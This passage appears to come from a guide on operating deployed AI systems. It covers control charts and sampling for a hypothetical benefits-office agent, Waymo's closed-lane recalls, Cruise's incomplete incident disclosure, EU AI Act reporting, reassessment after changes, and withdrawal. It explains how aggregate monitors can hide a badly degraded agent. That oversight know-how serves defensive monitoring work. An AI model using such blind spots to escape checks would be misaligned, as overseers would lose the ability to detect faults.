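If the assessment overestimated how many wrong flags the clerks catch, the number of successful appeals would quickly show it. If the clerks caught only 60% of wrong flags, about 119 appeals a month would succeed instead of 15. A low number is less informative, because it can also mean that few people understood the letter.

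### A control chart for the benefits office

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits showing how far it should vary by chance. The American engineer Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s for factories. The benefits office screens about 3,850 claims a week and flags 5.85% of them, or 225. The standard deviation of the weekly share is:

√(0.0585 × 0.9415 ÷ 3,850) = 0.38 percentage points

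The limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the average, which gives 4.7% and 7.0%. If nothing has changed, a weekly figure will fall outside them about once in seven years, so any that does is worth investigating. Limits of two standard deviations would catch smaller changes but cause two or three false alarms a year.

The formula assumes that claims are independent and that all weeks are alike. If claims bunch around a deadline, ordinary weeks will vary more than it predicts, and the office should base its limits on the variation it has recorded. It should also keep the average from the time of release. If it recalculates the average from recent weeks, the limits will move with a slow drift and the office will never detect it.

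The chart can miss serious faults. Suppose an update cuts the agent's detection rate from 90% to 45% and raises its false-positive rate from 5% to 5.45%.

| Per year | At release | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims flagged | 1,800 | 900 |
| Valid claims flagged | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Invalid claims missed | 200 | 1,100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 8% |
| Share of all claims flagged | 5.85% | 5.85% |

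The chart of the share of claims flagged looks the same even though the agent is much worse. It can also hide a fault that affects a small group of claims. If 77 claims a week mention holiday pay and the agent starts flagging half of them, the overall share flagged rises only to about 6.7%. A separate chart for those claims would show a jump from four or five flags a week to 38. Even a doubling of invalid claims, one kind of distribution shift, would raise the overall share only to 6.7%, and the weekly figure would take about a month on average to cross the limit.

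Experienced clerks who cannot see the agent's decisions therefore have to recheck a random sample of them. If they recheck 50 flags a week, they will find about 100 correct flags in a quarter at release and about 50 after the update, a difference too large to be chance. A single month's sample after the update would have only about an even chance of crossing a three-standard-deviation limit. The sample must also include claims the agent passed. Checking one in 100 of those for a year would find about two invalid claims at release and 11 after the update.

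### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026, and again in the autumn after the company had recalled and updated them. The spring entries in this table come from the amended recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA in July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
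| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee meets and restricts freeway driving until the company improves its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the cars, and begins to return them to freeways on 25 June |
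| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo releases an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

Wilkins (2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*) and Rivers report the autumn incidents in Waymo's November filing. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

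California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. The DMV acted because the hazard was repeated, even though Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane entries and its good average crash record was not in dispute.

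In its first response, in April, Waymo appears to have assumed that the main problem was failing to identify planned closures. A month later, the Bay Area cars drove between cones. Waymo attributed this to prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The June software was meant to recognise zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones and let remote staff help more. The fix relied on these improvements also working at closures unlike those in April and May, and the autumn entries suggest that they did not work well enough there.

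It is unclear whether the June fix helped. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in 38 days in the spring and 11 times in 40 days in the autumn. These counts are not directly comparable, because the fleet had grown by autumn and restrictions kept cars off freeways for part of the spring. A fair comparison would divide the entries by the number of closures the cars met, which Waymo should be able to estimate from its logs.

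The events of 18 May were probably the best reason for a wider review. The cars had reached the same hazard as in April through a different cause, so fixing each cause separately was unlikely to be enough. Reviewers could have listed all the situations in which a car might enter a closed lane, including closures with few cones and police roadblocks. Passengers could have contributed details. The Washington Times (2026) quotes one, Elliot Slade, who said his car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge.

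The first entry in October was another opportunity to pause. Waymo had restricted freeway driving the day after the May entries, but in the autumn it continued despite ten further entries. If it had decided to pause after a single entry following the fix, it would have done so about six weeks before California acted. A pause has drawbacks for passengers, and one entry might have been a fluke, but the company could have kept testing with specialists at the wheel, as it does now. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

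The closed-lane recall still had no final remedy at the end of November, and Waymo is keeping driverless cars off freeways for now. The other recall concerns police directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo finished updating the cars for that recall on 6 November. California will lift its ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work, and the state has set no date.

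It is similarly unclear whether the school-bus recall solved the problem. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September 2025, before police had issued a citation for the fault, and had updated every affected car by 17 November. Before the update, cars could drive on to avoid blocking a bus, and the update stopped this. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. The update may have removed one cause and left others. After a fix, an operator should therefore count how often the hazard occurs, whatever the cause.

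Temporary limits on where a system runs can also fail. In the flooded-lane recall, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, according to NHTSA. A month later, it suspended all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and problems with its cars driving into floods (SFist, 2026).

### Responding to an incident

Suppose an appeals officer at the benefits office notices that eight people have won appeals in one week because the agent had counted holiday pay from an old job as current earnings.

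The office should contain the problem without waiting to find its cause. It should remove the agent's permission to suspend payments, restore the payments the agent stopped over holiday pay, and send new claims of that kind to clerks. Staff should practise these steps in advance, because an improvised response can spread the fault, as it did at Knight Capital.

Before anyone changes the agent, the office should copy the logs, the exact model version, the agent's instructions, the documents it read and the replies from its tools. It should also record what the clerks saw and did. Because an agent can give different answers to the same claim, investigators may be unable to reproduce the fault later. The records should cover more than software. NHTSA's request to Waymo about school buses, sent during the agency's first inquiry, covers people involved since January 2014 in design, testing, complaints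 and lawsuits.

The office then has to tell the people affected, the supplier and any regulator with a right to know. Other offices that use the same agent need a warning too. A first notice can be short, but it should include the worst known facts and what is still uncertain.

An incomplete account of an incident harmed Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres.

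Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They tried to show video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection seems to have kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and staff did not describe it aloud. The company's early written reports to NHTSA also left it out. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the safety of the cars and misrepresentation by the company.

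Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, blamed the disclosure failure on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The chief executive resigned, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition, so the disclosure failure was not the only reason. If Cruise had mentioned the dragging in the first meeting, regulators could have judged the danger of the pull-over feature three weeks sooner.

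After finding that the agent misread holiday pay, the benefits office should also investigate why the test claims contained so little holiday pay, why clerks confirmed the suspensions, and why the office learned of the fault from appeals. The answers may lead the office to change the clerks' screens or workload as well as the agent.

The office should then reopen the safety case and find every part of it that depended on the failed assumption. If clerks missed most of the holiday-pay errors, for example, the assumed catch rate is wrong for other difficult claims too. The agent should not get back its power to suspend until someone has signed the revised safety case.

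### Reporting duties in the EU

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring those systems after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still complies. Much of the data will have to come from customers, so the benefits office's contract should specify which records it will share and how it will protect claimants' details.

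Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

| Incident | Latest date for a report after the provider or user becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
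| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

Those are outer limits, and a provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching off the agent's power to suspend would probably comply with this rule, but retraining the only copy would not.

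The reporting duty applies mainly when someone has been harmed, so a regulator may never learn of a near miss. If the hard-wired trip at the water works stops an overdose, nobody is harmed, but the event is still strong evidence about the controller. The reporting deadlines also start only when someone becomes aware of the incident, so they do little to protect claimants whose office never rechecks its decisions. For the benefits agent, these duties should apply in practice from December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules take effect.

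California also collects data on driverless cars as they operate. In April 2026, the state's DMV gained new enforcement tools and a larger role in collecting data. California State Assembly (2026) describes this as the most significant change to the DMV's rules since 2018.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A change needs reassessment if it could make any evidence in the safety case untrue. The size of the code change is a poor guide to whether reassessment is needed. For example, an August 2025 change to how Waymo's cars predicted other road users led them to pass stopped school buses.

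| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the language model | Repeated runs, error rates by group, attacks and inserted errors |
| The agent gains permission to change bank details | Hazard analysis and threat modelling |
| A new law raises the earnings limit | Accuracy tests, with new correct answers |
| The office halves the number of clerks | Inserted errors and the plan for working without the agent |
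| The water works adds a larger tank | The delay calculation, simulated nights and the handover boundary |

Teams should compare each new version with the last one they fully assessed. Ten updates that each lower the agent's detection rate by one percentage point might all pass as minor, but together they reduce it from 90% to 80%. If an urgent fix has to go out after shorter tests, the team should set a date by which it will either finish the assessment or remove the fix.

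A supplier can change a hosted model without telling anyone. The office should ask for a fixed version, record the version used for each decision, and run its own check. For example, it could run the same 400 old claims through the agent every night in a copy of its system. If about 16 decisions a night differed from the reference answers before release, the number should rarely exceed 28 by chance. If 40 differ one night, the office should stop suspensions and call the supplier. The set should include many difficult claims, because an update may not change the decisions on easy ones.

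Fully reassessing every update would discourage useful ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024.

The plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how it will deliver the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

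The water works could agree a similar plan with its supplier. Each spring, the supplier would retrain the controller on records that include the past year's storms. The new version would have to keep chlorine below two milligrams per litre in every simulated night and do no worse than the old one in past storms that neither had trained on. If it failed, the works would keep the old version. The plan would not cover a new sensor or a faster dosing rate. This arrangement suits changes that people can specify and test beforehand, so it would be of little use for a general language model whose next version may behave differently in ways nobody has listed.

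### Withdrawing a system

An operator may withdraw a system because it is unsafe, because the supplier stops supporting it, or because something simpler works as well. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its customers.

Withdrawing an AI system can also cause harm. If the benefits agent flags 45 claims a working day and clerks take two weeks to review each one, about 450 people will be waiting when the agent stops. The office needs a named person to finish those cases and enough clerks to handle new claims. It may be safer to immediately remove the agent's power to suspend benefits but phase out its sorting of claims over several months.

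The technical work includes closing the agent's accounts, checking which other programs used its output, and cancelling its access tokens, because a forgotten token can still be used to delete a database. At the water works, staff should physically disconnect the learned controller from the pump, then test the alarm and the trip in case either relied on a signal from the controller.

The office should keep the logs and a way to reproduce old decisions for as long as people can challenge those decisions. The AI Act's general minimum of six months for logs is too short for a benefit dispute that begins years later. If the office withdrew the agent for making mistakes, it also has to find the people whose benefits were wrongly suspended and pay them what they are owed.
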